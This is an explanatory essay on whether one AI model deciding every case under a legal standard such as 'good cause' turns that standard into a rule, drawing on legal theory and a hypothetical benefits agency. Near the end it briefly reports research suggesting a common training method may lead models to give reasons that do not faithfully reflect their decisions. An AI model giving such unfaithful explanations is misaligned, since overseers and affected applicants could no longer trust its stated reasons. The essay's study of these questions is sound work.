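# Does giving one AI model discretion turn standards into rules?

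## What are rules and standards, and what changes when one model decides every case?

Lawyers divide the norms that guide legal decisions into rules and standards. Lawmakers largely fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before a case arises. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", gets most of its content when somebody applies it. Legal scholars have argued for decades about which form suits which task, and they mostly assumed that hundreds of judges or thousands of officials would apply a standard, each judging the cases that reached them. A single AI model could now apply the same standard in all of those cases, and some scholars think this would turn the standard into a rule.

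### Two ways to write a norm

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give some everyday examples of rules: drivers may not exceed 45 miles per hour, poisons must be labeled, and a US president must be at least thirty-five. Their example of a standard is a grocery store's duty to take reasonable care of its customers when there is a spill on its floor. No legislature has set a time limit, such as three minutes, for mopping it up, so a judge or jury decides afterwards whether the store took reasonable care under the circumstances. Knowing how long other stores take doesn't settle the question, because the jury also has to judge how long a store *should* take.

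The same legal question can be governed by a rule or a standard. When a car accident involves more than one US state, a court must first choose which state's law to apply. Under Wyoming's rule, judges apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Under South Dakota's standard, they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses this pair in a test case taken from an earlier experiment on federal judges. A driver injures his friend, and the court puts her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska has no cap, so the choice of law changes the award by $500,000. The Wyoming judge only needs to know where the crash happened, while the South Dakota judge has to compare each state's links with the case, although in the test case earlier decisions point to the state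 where both friends live.

Standards usually leave more discretion than rules, meaning the room a decision-maker has to choose among outcomes that the norm permits. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recounts the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's argument that judges need some discretion because nobody can specify in advance what to do in every future circumstance. Hart reasoned that drafters do not know all the facts that will arise, and have not fully settled what they would want if those facts did arise. Someone listing excuses for late paperwork in 1985 would have left out the failed website, and would have had no view on whether a claimant should have tried again the next morning.

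### Timing and cost

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while judges or officials give a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be one line long or fill a thousand pages of tables.

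Kaplow used a thought experiment to hold the level of detail constant. He imagined listing the outcome a standard would produce in every possible case, then writing a rule that assigns those outcomes to those cases. He called this the "rule equivalent to the standard". The rule and the standard give the same result in every case and differ only in when someone works out their content. No drafter could compile such a list for a phrase like "reasonable care", so the equivalent rule remained theoretical.

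Timing affects who bears the costs and when. Rules typically cost more to create because the drafters have to research and settle the hard questions at the start. Standards cost more to use because each person has to guess what the standard will require, and each adjudicator has to work it out afresh. A lawmaker pays the drafting cost once, while the cost of application recurs with every case. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs $500,000 to draft and $10 per case to apply, while a standard costs $20,000 to draft and $30 per case. The rule costs $480,000 more at the start and saves $20 per case, so it breaks even after 24,000 cases. That would take 600 years for a licensing question that comes up forty times a year, but about nine days for an office that handles a million cases a year.

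Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act on a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas they learn what a standard requires only after they have acted. Clermont (2020) notes in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, a survey of the field, that both arguments favour rules for situations that recur often.

### Why lawmakers still use standards

A rule can forbid harmless conduct and allow the harm it was meant to prevent. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a case where someone bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule but does the floor no harm, while a guest in muddy socks obeys the rule and dirties the floor. Lawyers call the first problem over-inclusion and the second under-inclusion, and any rule that people fix in advance will have some of both. A standard such as "keep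 the floor clean" handles both guests correctly if whoever applies it has good sense.

Hosts applying the same standard will disagree about slightly dusty sandals, and a guest cannot know the answer before arriving. Rules tend to produce consistent and predictable decisions, which help people plan but also help them find loopholes. Standards fit the particular case better and need less amendment as circumstances change, but their results depend more on who decides. Clermont finds no formula for choosing between them. American tax law consists mostly of rules, while antitrust law relies heavily on standards.

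The line between rules and standards is also less clear than Kaplow's definition suggests. Clermont reports that scholars disagree about what distinguishes them. Some look to timing and others to how specific the wording is, while Clermont would prefer to ask whether a norm is a checklist of yes-or-no conditions or calls for weighing matters of degree. Whichever test one adopts, a norm's wording is a poor guide to how it works in practice. For example, the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure say a judge should let a party amend its pleadings "when justice so requires". This is worded as a standard, but it works like a rule early in a lawsuit, when judges routinely allow a prompt amendment, partly to avoid reversal on appeal. A de facto rule is a regular pattern of decisions that works like a rule even though no one enacted it.

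### Noise and bias

When many people apply one standard, their decisions can be biased or noisy. Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021) reproduces a passage that illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that reads too high on average is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time you step on it is noisy. In legal decisions, bias is error in one direction that remains after many decisions are averaged, and noise is unwanted variation among decisions in cases that should come out the same.

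In *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein identifies several sources of noise in government offices. Judges differ in general strictness, so one grants asylum or disability benefits freely and another rarely does. They also differ in which claims they doubt, as when one judge doubts claims of depression but readily accepts chronic pain and a colleague does the reverse. Mood matters too, and the same judge is stricter when tired than after a good night's sleep. An applicant's result therefore depends partly on which judge hears the case and on what day.

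Sunstein's remedy for noise is to use an algorithm, which may be biased but will "give the same answer every time". He had argued earlier, in *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), that removing noise both reduces errors and prevents unequal treatment, while conceding that algorithms can reproduce discrimination in their data. The argument is strongest where everyone agrees that two cases should come out the same. That is harder to say under a standard, because two officials can reach different results that are both within their discretion. The difference might be noise, or it might be a reasonable disagreement that the lawmaker chose to allow.

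### What "one model" means

Here, a model is a trained AI system, usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT. It is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is called a weight. Developers set the weights by running the network on enormous quantities of text while a training algorithm adjusts them to reduce the network's mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Further training then rewards some kinds of answer and penalises others. Nobody writes out the model's behaviour line by line, as programmers do with ordinary software.

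Once training ends, an organisation can run the model on new text, called the prompt, without changing the weights. A government office's prompt might contain standing instructions, the wording of the legal standard and one applicant's file. The office can run thousands of copies at once, all with the same weights, so they lack the variety of upbringing and temperament found among a thousand human officers.

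The same weights can produce different answers to the same case, "grant" on one run and "refuse" on another. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Patel and colleagues therefore put each of their twenty-five questions about reasonable conduct to each model twenty times and studied the spread of answers. Sunstein's promise of the same answer every time fits a fixed scoring formula better than a language model. Still, the models' answers in Patel's study varied less than the human participants' did, and the models occasionally treated a variable standard as an invariant rule.

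Judges have begun to take the use of such models seriously. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, wrote in 2024 that he had at first found it ludicrous to use them to interpret legal texts, but had since arrived at "a pretty firm 'maybe.'"

### A million requests for more time

A hypothetical agency pays benefits and sets deadlines for paperwork. Its statute lets it waive a missed deadline for "good cause" but does not define the phrase. Each year it receives 1,000,000 waiver requests from people who were in hospital, people whose mother had just died, people whose letter went to an old address, people who misread the form, and some who forgot and made up an excuse.

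At first, 1,000 officers decide the requests, about 1,000 each. They share the statute and some training, but they differ on how sick a person must be to be excused for missing a deadline and how lenient to be about a third late filing. The agency then replaces them with one model under one prompt and leaves both unchanged for the year, while the words "good cause" remain in the statute.

On one view, the agency has changed its staff but not its law. The opposing thesis is that the model's dispositions now work like a single rule that nobody wrote. Each officer also had dispositions, so the old arrangement contained something like 1,000 rough and shifting rules, and applicants couldn't know which one would govern their requests. The model has one pattern of decisions, which its weights and prompt largely fix before the year's first request arrives. This pattern resembles the list of outcomes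 in Kaplow's thought experiment, which no drafter could compile, except that no lawmaker has approved it and no applicant can look it up. The model also changes Kaplow's comparison of costs, because it can make judging requests against an open standard cheap, when that used to be the expensive part. This weakens the old reason for writing rules in busy fields.

The idea predates current models. In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Casey and Niblett forecast that lawmakers would set broad goals and machines would translate them into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for every scenario, which they called micro-directives. Saul Levmore and Frank Fagan wrote in 2019, in a line that Clermont quotes, that AI "can turn standards into rules". Casey and Niblett were describing deliberate lawmaking, whereas in the agency's case nobody sets out to make a rule. It is debatable whether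 the resulting pattern is a rule, and philosophers such as Frederick Schauer require more than regularity before they call something one.

If the thesis is right, it affects errors, fairness and where someone chooses the values behind a decision. Suppose 10,000 people a year apply for a waiver with much the same story, that their letter went to an old address. If 600 of the officers accept that story and 400 do not, about 6,000 applicants get their waiver and 4,000 are refused. A model with a settled disposition grants nearly all 10,000 waivers or refuses nearly all of them. If refusal is the wrong answer, the officers make about 4,000 mistakes, and the model makes either almost none or almost 10,000, all of them the same mistake.

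Using one model largely ends an unfairness that existed under the officers, when two people with the same excuse could get opposite answers because different officers handled their files. But an applicant whose circumstances the model weighs badly no longer has any chance of drawing a more sympathetic officer, for as long as the agency keeps the model and the prompt.

Applying "good cause" also requires value choices, such as whether confusion counts as well as illness, and whether it is worse to refuse a deserving applicant or to excuse an undeserving one. A thousand officers used to make these choices case by case, with the applicant's letter in front of them. With one model, the developer's staff who decided what to reward in training and the official who wrote the prompt settle much of the answer before anyone has missed a deadline. Some of them may never have heard of the agency's deadlines.

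## How did standards harden into rules before AI?

Judges were turning standards into rules long before computers existed. In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, described how this happened in negligence cases, where a jury decides whether someone took as much care as a prudent person would have. Holmes thought courts should leave that question to juries only for a time. When the same kind of accident keeps coming up, juries may keep giving the same answer, and the judge learns from them what prudence requires. If they keep disagreeing, the judge has to settle the matter. Holmes expected a judge with years of trial experience to represent the community's common sense better than an average jury, and to decide more and more questions without a jury.

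One of Holmes's examples was a passenger who slipped on a railway company's stairs, whose brass edging had worn smooth with use. A jury found for the passenger, but the court threw out the verdict because many people had used the stairs without an accident. The court ruled only that there was no evidence of negligence, but Holmes read the decision as a narrow rule that a railway with stairs like these had done all it had to do. English courts went further in disputes over new buildings that blocked a neighbour's daylight. They leaned towards a formula under which a building should ordinarily be no taller than its distance from the neighbour's windows. Holmes admitted that any such line is partly arbitrary and could have been drawn a little to either side.

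He favoured the process mainly because people ought to be able to find out what the law expects of them. But he thought it would stall where a kind of accident rarely recurred or involved too many circumstances, and where the standard itself was changing fast, as in some medical treatment.

### A rule for railway crossings

Forty-six years later Holmes wrote a rule of this kind himself. Nathan Goodman was driving a truck over a railway crossing in daylight when a train going at least 60 miles an hour killed him. According to his widow, a building blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to 5 or 6 miles an hour. A jury found for her and an appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman* (1927). It held that courts should not leave due care to the jury where they can set a clear standard of conduct. Holmes wrote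 that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near must stop and get out of his vehicle, though he would seldom have to do more than stop and look.

The rule from Goodman's case lasted less than seven years in that form. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped his truck before a crossing, looked and listened. Box cars on a side track blocked his view, and he heard no bell or whistle. He drove on and a passenger train hit him. The lower courts followed Goodman's case and ruled against him without letting a jury decide. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered what would have happened if Pokora had obeyed the rule. He would have had to walk forward to look, then walk back and start the truck. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so it could have reached the crossing by the time he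 did. If he had left the truck on the side track, a locomotive might have pushed the box cars into it. In practice, drivers did not get out at crossings, and Cardozo urged particular caution about rules with "no background of experience". The Court limited the earlier decision and sent Pokora's case back for a jury to consider.

Cardozo's objection fits what Holmes wrote in 1881. Holmes described an experienced judge who builds a rule out of many verdicts, but the duty to get out of the car came from a single accident. Cardozo even thought the Court had not needed that duty to decide the case, because Goodman had 18 feet of clear space in which he could have seen the train.

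### How those who apply a standard narrow it

Frederick Schauer used the term rulification for what happens when the people who apply a standard turn it into more specific rules. It can happen without anyone intending it. Coenen (2014), in *Rules Against Rulification*, imagines a theme park sign that reads "must be mature enough to ride". Someone turns away a twelve-year-old and admits an otherwise similar thirteen-year-old. If later decision-makers have to follow both decisions, the sign has begun to mean that teenagers may ride. A decision to turn away a visitor who cut in line adds another rule. The sign's wording stays the same, but anyone who reads the past decisions can now predict most future ones.

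Courts that follow precedent can move towards rules more easily than away from them. If a higher court has said "mature enough", a lower court can add an age limit without contradicting it. But a lower court that admits someone an inch too short when the higher court has said "at least five feet tall" has to explain why it is not disobeying.

Schauer was more interested in how judges deliberately narrow standards. Peat (2021), in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Interpretation of Standards*, recounts Schauer's argument that judges resist the freedom of standards almost as much as the strictness of rules. They write tests with several stages, rely on earlier decisions and borrow norms from other areas of law. International judges do this too, although no formal system of precedent binds them, so binding precedent cannot be the whole explanation.

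Schauer suggested that standards harden into rules partly because people find it unpleasant to choose among too many options. In one experiment, shoppers at a Californian grocery could taste jams from a display of either six or twenty-four. About 30% of those who tasted from the small display bought a jar, against 3% at the large one. Peat looked for a similar aversion in 461 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from 1994 to 2019. That court often surveys the laws of its member states and, if most of them agree, reads the human rights convention in line with them. Peat concluded that the judges do this partly to escape an overwhelming choice. The evidence is suggestive at best, since we can't tell from a judgment what the judges found unpleasant. A wish for legal certainty could produce the same habit, and some later experiments on choice found no effect.

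### When a higher court forbids it

Some higher courts have tried to stop standards from hardening into rules. US police may search a car if there is a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime, and they often rely on a trained dog that reacts to the smell of drugs. Florida's supreme court decided that the prosecution must always produce certain evidence about the dog, including its training records, its performance in the field and its handler's experience. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this list. It held that a gap in the dog's records should not invalidate the search if other evidence showed that the dog was reliable, and that judges had to use common sense and consider all the facts together.

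Coenen collected similar commands from patent, copyright and remedies law, and from the law on government takings of property, and called them "rules against rulification". These commands keep decisions closer to the facts of each case. But they also stop lower courts from trying out more specific rules, so the Supreme Court can't learn from those trials which rules work. They may also make the law look more uniform than it is, because judges who recite the same test can still decide differently. Coenen therefore advises the Court to use such commands cautiously.

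Such a command works best against deliberate rule-making, such as Florida's list, and is much weaker against habit. A judge who trusts every certified dog's alert can keep doing so while writing in each opinion that he considered all the circumstances. An agency that ordered a model to judge each request on its own facts would face the same limit, because the order would not show whether the model had done so.

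The Supreme Court has not consistently followed its own advice. *Rules Against Rulification* describes it forbidding checklists, but *Stepification* (2021) describes it expanding a two-step test for deferring to government agencies into a longer checklist. Critics had asked the Court to replace the test with a looser weighing of factors, but it kept the test and added steps, arguably for a total of five.

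However, standards do not always harden. Clermont traces how the US test for preliminary injunctions (orders that hold a situation in place until trial) changed from four yes-or-no conditions, taken in order, to a sliding scale on which the judge balances the same four factors. The law for deciding which state's rules govern an accident also moved from rules towards standards, and may now be moving back.

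### Keeping many deciders consistent

Precedent and a dislike of open choices could affect a judge working alone, but other pressures arise because many people have to apply the same norm. Antonin Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, began *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989) with Aristotle's view that personal judgement should govern only where general rules cannot settle the matter. He also argued that the Court can review only a tiny share of lower-court decisions. If it announces a standard and applies it to one set of facts, many judges will apply it to other facts in their own ways, and the Court will never correct most of the differences. A rule needs less supervision, so Scalia thought the Court should lay one down wherever it could.

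Lawson and Calabresi (2014), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law*, replied that the US Constitution often prescribes standards, and that a judge faithful to the text should not replace them with rules. Coenen thinks this reads too much into the text, because a constitution can use a standard without forbidding judges to make it more specific.

Schauer (2005), in *Rule-based decision-making in the development of legal institutions in political environments*, describes a similar change in English law. The common law gave judges wide discretion when people believed that judges' shared training and background would lead them to the best answer. As people came to see that judges would not all reach the same answer, and did not represent every part of society, detailed rules replaced some of that discretion. Even equity, the branch of English law that began as a way around rigid rules, became a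 system of rules.

Large caseloads also push officials to replace standards with rules. Under US law, a worker qualifies for disability benefits only if she cannot do her old job or, given her age, education and experience, any other kind of paid work that exists in the national economy. Officials used to decide case by case whether suitable jobs existed. In 1978 the government issued a set of tables called the grid to make these decisions faster and more consistent. An official determines the claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience, then looks up in the grid whether suitable jobs exist.

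The grid reached the Supreme Court in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The claimant had worked as a hotel maid until, by her account, a back condition and high blood pressure stopped her. As the Social Security Administration's *SSR 83-46c* (1983) records, the hearing judge found that she was 52 and could still do "light work". He then used the grid to find that she was not disabled. An appeals court objected that the government should have named particular jobs she could do. The Supreme Court upheld the grid. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for eight of the nine justices, reasoned that a right to an individual hearing does not prevent an agency from settling "certain classes of issues" by general rule. He said claimants had enough protection if the agency had tested its facts fairly when it made the rule. The grid turned only part of the standard into a rule, since the hearing judge still had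 to decide from the evidence how much work the claimant could do.

Facebook's moderation standards also hardened into rules, without pressure from statute or precedent. The legal scholar Kate Klonick reported in 2018 that the company's first moderators worked from loose standards, which were enough for a small team with a common outlook. As posts multiplied and the company took on many more reviewers from different backgrounds, it replaced the standards with detailed rules. Reviewers on different continents no longer shared a sense of what was offensive, and written rules helped them reach the same result.

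### What remains when there is one decider

Some of these pressures disappear when an agency replaces a thousand officers with one model, as in the example of the million requests for more time. Precedent hardened the theme park's sign because each decision-maker had to follow the last. The model's weights stay fixed all year, so its answer to the first request doesn't affect its answer to the thousandth unless the agency adds past decisions to the prompt. The model also doesn't gather experience from case to case, unlike Holmes's trial judge. It may still adopt rules that people have already made if court decisions about "good cause" appear in its training text or prompt.

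Workload also matters less, because an agency that can use a model to judge each request at low cost has less need for a table like the grid. Its remaining staff may still want a checklist if they have to review many of the model's decisions.

With one model, the agency has little need to coordinate many decision-makers. Scalia worried about judges whom the Supreme Court could not supervise, and Facebook worried about reviewers who disagreed with one another. If a court finds the model too strict with people whose letters went to an old address, the agency can change the prompt for every later request.

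This is evidence against the thesis that one model will turn a standard into a rule. Scalia's rules, Facebook's rules and, to some extent, the grid were ways of getting many people to agree. An agency with one model could leave "good cause" as open as the statute does and still get fairly consistent answers. Schauer observes that discretion looks most attractive when decision-makers share values, background and skills. Copies of one model have more in common than any group of judges.

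Schauer also gives a reason for rules that applies however many deciders there are. Outsiders who distrust an institution can check its conduct against a published rule more easily than they can check its discretion. Applicants who distrust the model may therefore press the agency to write down what counts as good cause, even if the agency no longer needs the list to keep its decisions consistent.

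The model's decisions can follow a fixed pattern without any of these pressures. Holmes's judge needed years of verdicts to form a settled view about worn stairs, while the model starts with its dispositions largely in place.

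## In what sense can a model's judgement be a rule?

People who call a norm a rule may mean that its content was settled before anyone acted, that it treats like cases alike, that it leaves out facts that would otherwise matter, that it holds even when the result is bad, or that people can find out in advance what it requires. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour has all five features, so drivers and judges rarely need to tell them apart. A model's decisions can have some and lack others, so each feature needs its own test.

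The tests can give different results, as two imagined models show. Both decide the agency's million requests to waive a missed deadline for "good cause". The strict model refuses every work-related excuse, whatever the details. The weighing model considers every detail of a file, such as how long the applicant was ill, how late the form arrived and whether she phoned to warn the agency, and always weighs them the same way. Assume that the waiver exists to protect people who could not reasonably have filed on time, that the agency changes nothing during the year, and that the same file always produces the same answer.

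### Content that nobody has worked out

Both models look like rules by Kaplow's test of timing, because their weights and prompt are set before the year's first request. But a legislature that sets a speed limit of 45 has already worked out the answer for a car doing 50, whereas nobody at the agency or the developer has worked out an answer for a widower who filed nine days late after a flood. The weighing model's weights fix that answer only in the sense that running the model on his request would produce it.

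Most such computations will never run. If just thirty yes-or-no facts could affect a decision, they could combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Even if each of the million applicants had a different combination, the agency would see fewer than one in a thousand of the possible cases in a year. The weights also determine the outcomes of all the others, and no official could read the full list of outcomes to approve it.

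This only partly fits Kaplow's scheme, because the content is settled early, as with a rule, but someone still has to extract it case by case, as with a standard. The strict model is easier to describe, since anyone who notices how it treats work can state that part of its list in one sentence.

The content also stays settled only while the agency keeps the same model and prompt. Legislators amend a speed limit in public, but an official could edit the prompt without announcing it. People who had already missed their deadlines would then face a pattern of decisions that did not exist when they missed them. Unless something obliges the agency to keep the model and prompt as they are, settling the content in advance gives applicants little protection.

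### Like answers for like facts

Both imagined models give the same answer to the same file by assumption. A real language model's answers can vary from run to run, but the agency can largely remove this variation by always taking the most probable answer. No two real files are identical, though, so someone still has to decide what makes two cases alike.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* recounts Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many others. Comparing cases therefore requires a view about which similarities matter. Two applicants might both be away from home in the week of the deadline, one on an oil rig and the other at her dying father's bedside. The strict model groups the rig worker with every other employee. The weighing model may group the two applicants together, since neither could get to a post office. Each model is consistent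 by its own measure of similarity, so consistency can't show which of them follows a rule.

The agency might try to settle what counts by adding past decisions to the prompt. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes an old definition under which a precedent can serve later judges as "an example or rule". Suppose the prompt contains three refusals, all for applicants who blamed long hours at work and had known about the deadline for two months. A model could infer the rule that work is no excuse, or it could treat the decisions as examples of people who had plenty of warning. Both readings fit all three decisions, but they lead to different answers for a paramedic who was called in without notice and kept on duty past the deadline.

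Hart illustrated the difficulty of teaching by example with a father who takes off his hat as he enters a church, to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from the act alone which parts of it to copy. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* concludes that rules and examples depend on each other. A ban on vehicles in a park gets its meaning from examples of vehicles, and the examples are useful only once someone has said which of their features count.

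Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed giving models a library of cases to reason from. Experts name the facts that would change their judgement, such as a person's age. A language model then writes versions of each case in which that fact varies, and members of the public judge the results. Such a library could show where people draw a line on age, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that developers can't tell from it which other features a model will treat as important in a new case. The agency's precedents could therefore push a model towards strictness or towards weighing, and officials could not tell which by reading them.

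### Facts that a rule leaves out

Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991), summarised in his *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), gives the philosophical account that best fits these two models. He defines a rule as an entrenched generalisation. One of his examples is a minimum driving age of sixteen, meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. Age is only a rough guide to responsibility, so the limit excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults.

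An official who treats the age limit as transparent decides by its purpose. She would let a careful fifteen-year-old drive, and the limit would be only a rule of thumb. If she treats it as opaque, she would refuse him however well he drives, because she takes the limit itself as a reason to refuse. The generalisation is entrenched only in this second case. Schauer therefore regards a rule as a status that a generalisation can have, so the same words can be a rule in one office and a rule of thumb in another.

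The strict model behaves as if its generalisation about work were entrenched. Work is often a weak excuse, because most people know their shifts in advance. But the paramedic spent the two days before the deadline on duty in a flood, which is relevant given the purpose of the waiver. The weighing model grants her request, while the strict model refuses it along with that of the man who says he was busy.

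Schauer would call the weighing model's method particularistic, because it aims at the best result in each case and treats generalisations only as approximate guides. Repeating the method does not change this, because uniformity concerns how decisions compare with one another, while entrenchment concerns how each decision relates to the norm's purpose. A thousand officers would be following a rule if they all refused work excuses on principle. An officer who considered everything in every file would not be following one, even if a perfect memory and an even temper made the decisions uniform.

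The weighing model's weights also apply to whole classes of cases, so one could object that it follows a very long rule. Schauer treats the difference between rules and particularistic judgement as a matter of degree. On his account, a norm is more rule-like when its categories are large and are applied without looking to the purpose behind them. The weighing model's categories are narrow and open to that purpose, which puts it close to the particularistic end.

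But a model can consider everything relevant to a provision's immediate purpose and still ignore facts relevant to a broader one. The waiver protects people who could not file on time, while the benefit itself may exist to keep poor families fed. Suppose the model considers everything that bears on whether an applicant could have filed, but gives no weight to the fact that a man who forgot has three hungry children. It leaves out nothing relevant to the waiver's purpose, but relative to the benefit's purpose it applies an entrenched generalisation that people who forget don't qualify.

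A model can also become strict because people choose a strict reading of the standard. In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) examined how someone might automate the prudent-person test for negligence. Sheppard pointed out that the vagueness of standards leaves room for rival readings, some of them close to formulas, although lawyers usually assume that standards are hard to turn into computer code. One reading equates reasonable care with average conduct. Under another, named after the American judge Learned Hand, it is careless to omit a precaution if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. If a $100 handrail would have removed a 1% chance of a $50,000 injury, leaving it out was careless, because $100 is less than $500.

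Sheppard expected supporters of automation to be drawn to fringe readings, such as average conduct, because they would be cheaper to build. He argued that the speed of automation depends partly on how far people are willing to bend the law. A society that let a spinning wheel settle its disputes could automate its courts at once. He also expected better technology to eventually make the mainstream readings cheap enough to build. Language models have partly done this, since an agency can now give a model the words "good cause" as they stand. The agency might still prefer a formula, such as whether most people with the same excuse file late, because auditors can check that against the records. In that case, an official would have written the rule before the model decided anything.

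### When the answer is wrong

A decision-maker who usually skips the details of work excuses might still relent when the result is plainly absurd. An appeals officer could test for this by adding a note to the paramedic's file, explaining that a refusal would defeat the purpose of the waiver, and running the model again. If the model now grants the request, its refusal of work excuses was only a rule of thumb. If it still refuses, the generalisation is entrenched. In a review of *Playing by the Rules*, the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew emphasises that entrenched generalisations control decisions even when a "recalcitrant experience" conflicts with the reason for having them.

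Schauer's definition depends on what decision-makers treat as a reason, and people disagree about whether a model treats anything as a reason. The appeals officer can set that dispute aside, because she only needs to see how the model's answers change when the facts change.

Schauer describes a middle position he calls rule-sensitive particularism, in which a decision-maker looks for the best result in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. A model that worked this way would refuse a borderline work excuse to keep its practice predictable, but would still grant the paramedic's. Schauer thinks the legal systems we know best are also mixed, with a limited set of rules that judges normally follow but can override.

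The weighing model makes a different kind of mistake. Suppose that after training it gives grief too little weight, and so refuses people who lost a grandparent in the week of the deadline. It will refuse nearly all of them all year, and to them this will look like a rule that grandparents don't count. In Schauer's terms it is a misjudgement, because the model gives the bad answer by misjudging what the purpose requires, whereas someone following a rule gives it because the rule requires it. A note explaining that the funeral was abroad might change the weighing model's answer, but no note about work will change the strict model's.

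The distinction does little to help the bereaved if nobody writes that note. I think the thesis that one model turns a standard into a rule is strongest here. A model can judge most cases on their merits and still have faults that act as rules in some kinds of case. Nobody chose these rules, and nobody may know they exist until enough of the people they affect compare their letters.

### Knowing the answer in advance

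In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described eight ways of failing to make law, using a fictional king called Rex. Rex writes a code of law but keeps it secret, and his subjects complain that they are being judged by rules they cannot learn. Fuller thought publication mattered even if few citizens ever read the laws, because it opens them to criticism and lets people check whether officials follow them. The agency's applicants are in much the same position as Rex's subjects, except that the agency, unlike Rex, doesn't know what rules its model applies.

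With the strict model, the agency could solve the problem by publishing one sentence about work. Publishing the weighing model's parameters would not help, because applicants could not tell from billions of numbers whether to expect a waiver.

Casey and Niblett's microdirectives could avoid this problem. When someone faces a legal choice, a machine finds the command for her circumstances in its catalogue and tells her what to do, so she never has to read the catalogue. A driver's dashboard, for example, might show the speed limit that applies to her on that road in the current weather. Casey and Niblett argue that she would get an instruction as clear as a rule and as well fitted to her situation as a standard, so lawmakers would no longer have to choose between the two.

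Writers disagree about whether a microdirective is a rule. *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives* (Eliot, 2020) describes a body of legal rules that machines derive from standards. *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (Schneier on Security, 2023) contrasts microdirectives with both general rules and standards, because each microdirective is tailored to one specific circumstance. Schauer's account supports the second description. He writes that a rule differs from a command in covering a class of events, and that "there are no rules for particulars."

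A microdirective would give drivers good advance notice, and its content would be settled before they act. But its designers would want it to reflect every fact that the law's purpose makes relevant, and to change when it misfires, which is the opposite of entrenchment. Notice and close fit used to be hard to combine because nobody could work out millions of tailored answers ahead of time. If machines can, lawmakers may no longer have to choose between them. The distinction between rules and standards would remain, because lawmakers would still have to decide whether any generalisation should hold when it misfires. In a lecture reported by the Becker Friedman Institute, Casey also made the more modest claim that the distinction lacks a coherent, unifying principle, and that new technology is making this more evident.

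The agency could try something similar with a web page where people describe their situation and learn whether their excuse would be enough. This would help a mother deciding whether to leave a sick child with a neighbour so that she can file on time. It wouldn't help a man in a coma, and it would let a dishonest applicant adjust his story until it worked. It would meet only part of Fuller's concern, because people who see one answer at a time can't easily criticise the whole pattern of answers.

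The phrase "good cause" also does not state a goal that a machine could pursue. The surest way to avoid undeserved waivers is to refuse everyone, and the surest way to avoid unfair refusals is to grant everyone a waiver, so someone would have to decide how many mistakes of one kind are worth accepting to prevent one of the other.

Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, rejects the ambition behind microdirectives. He argues that fair legal process depends on a responsible person giving reasons in language that others can follow. His example of pure automation is a red-light camera whose fines come straight out of the motorist's bank account, with no appeal. No official's bias affects the fine, but Pasquale thinks the automation only moves responsibility to the people who wrote the software. He wants named people to answer for such judgements and explain them. He does not object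 to a chatbot that issues fishing licences, and he would rather software assist lawyers than replace them. He also wants to preserve articulable standards, meaning open-ended norms whose application someone can explain in words.

Pasquale was mainly concerned with computer code, which removes the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language. A language model works in ordinary language and can give a paragraph of reasons for every refusal, which answers part of his objection. But those reasons may not reflect what produced the decision. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites researchers who argue that a common training method may discourage models from explaining their answers faithfully. The agency could have an official sign each refusal and take responsibility for its reasons, but with a million requests a year, the official might sign many refusals without reading them.

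Pasquale's demand for reasons also goes beyond the five tests. If the agency published the strict model's ban on work excuses, kept it unchanged and applied it to everyone without exception, the ban would be a rule by all five. It would still fail his requirement if no official could explain why work should never count as an excuse.

### Why keep rules at all?

If something like the weighing model can exist, the thesis could be reversed. Lawmakers accept rules that misfire because rules bring consistency, low running costs and advance notice. A single model is consistent and cheap to run without a rule, which eases Scalia's worry about supervision, and a page that gives answers in advance can supply at least some of the notice. On this view, the agency no longer gains anything by refusing the paramedic. A strict model is then a bad model that the agency should correct or replace, and "good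 cause" can work as the legislature wrote it.

There is some evidence that a vague norm can be enough to guide a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an experiment by Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on how detailed a model's written principles need to be. They trained one model on a single general principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. It detected harmfulness better than a model trained on people's ratings of its answers, though more specific principles gave the researchers finer control over particular kinds of behaviour. The experiment tested how a model behaves in conversation, which is a different task from judging an excuse for a late form.

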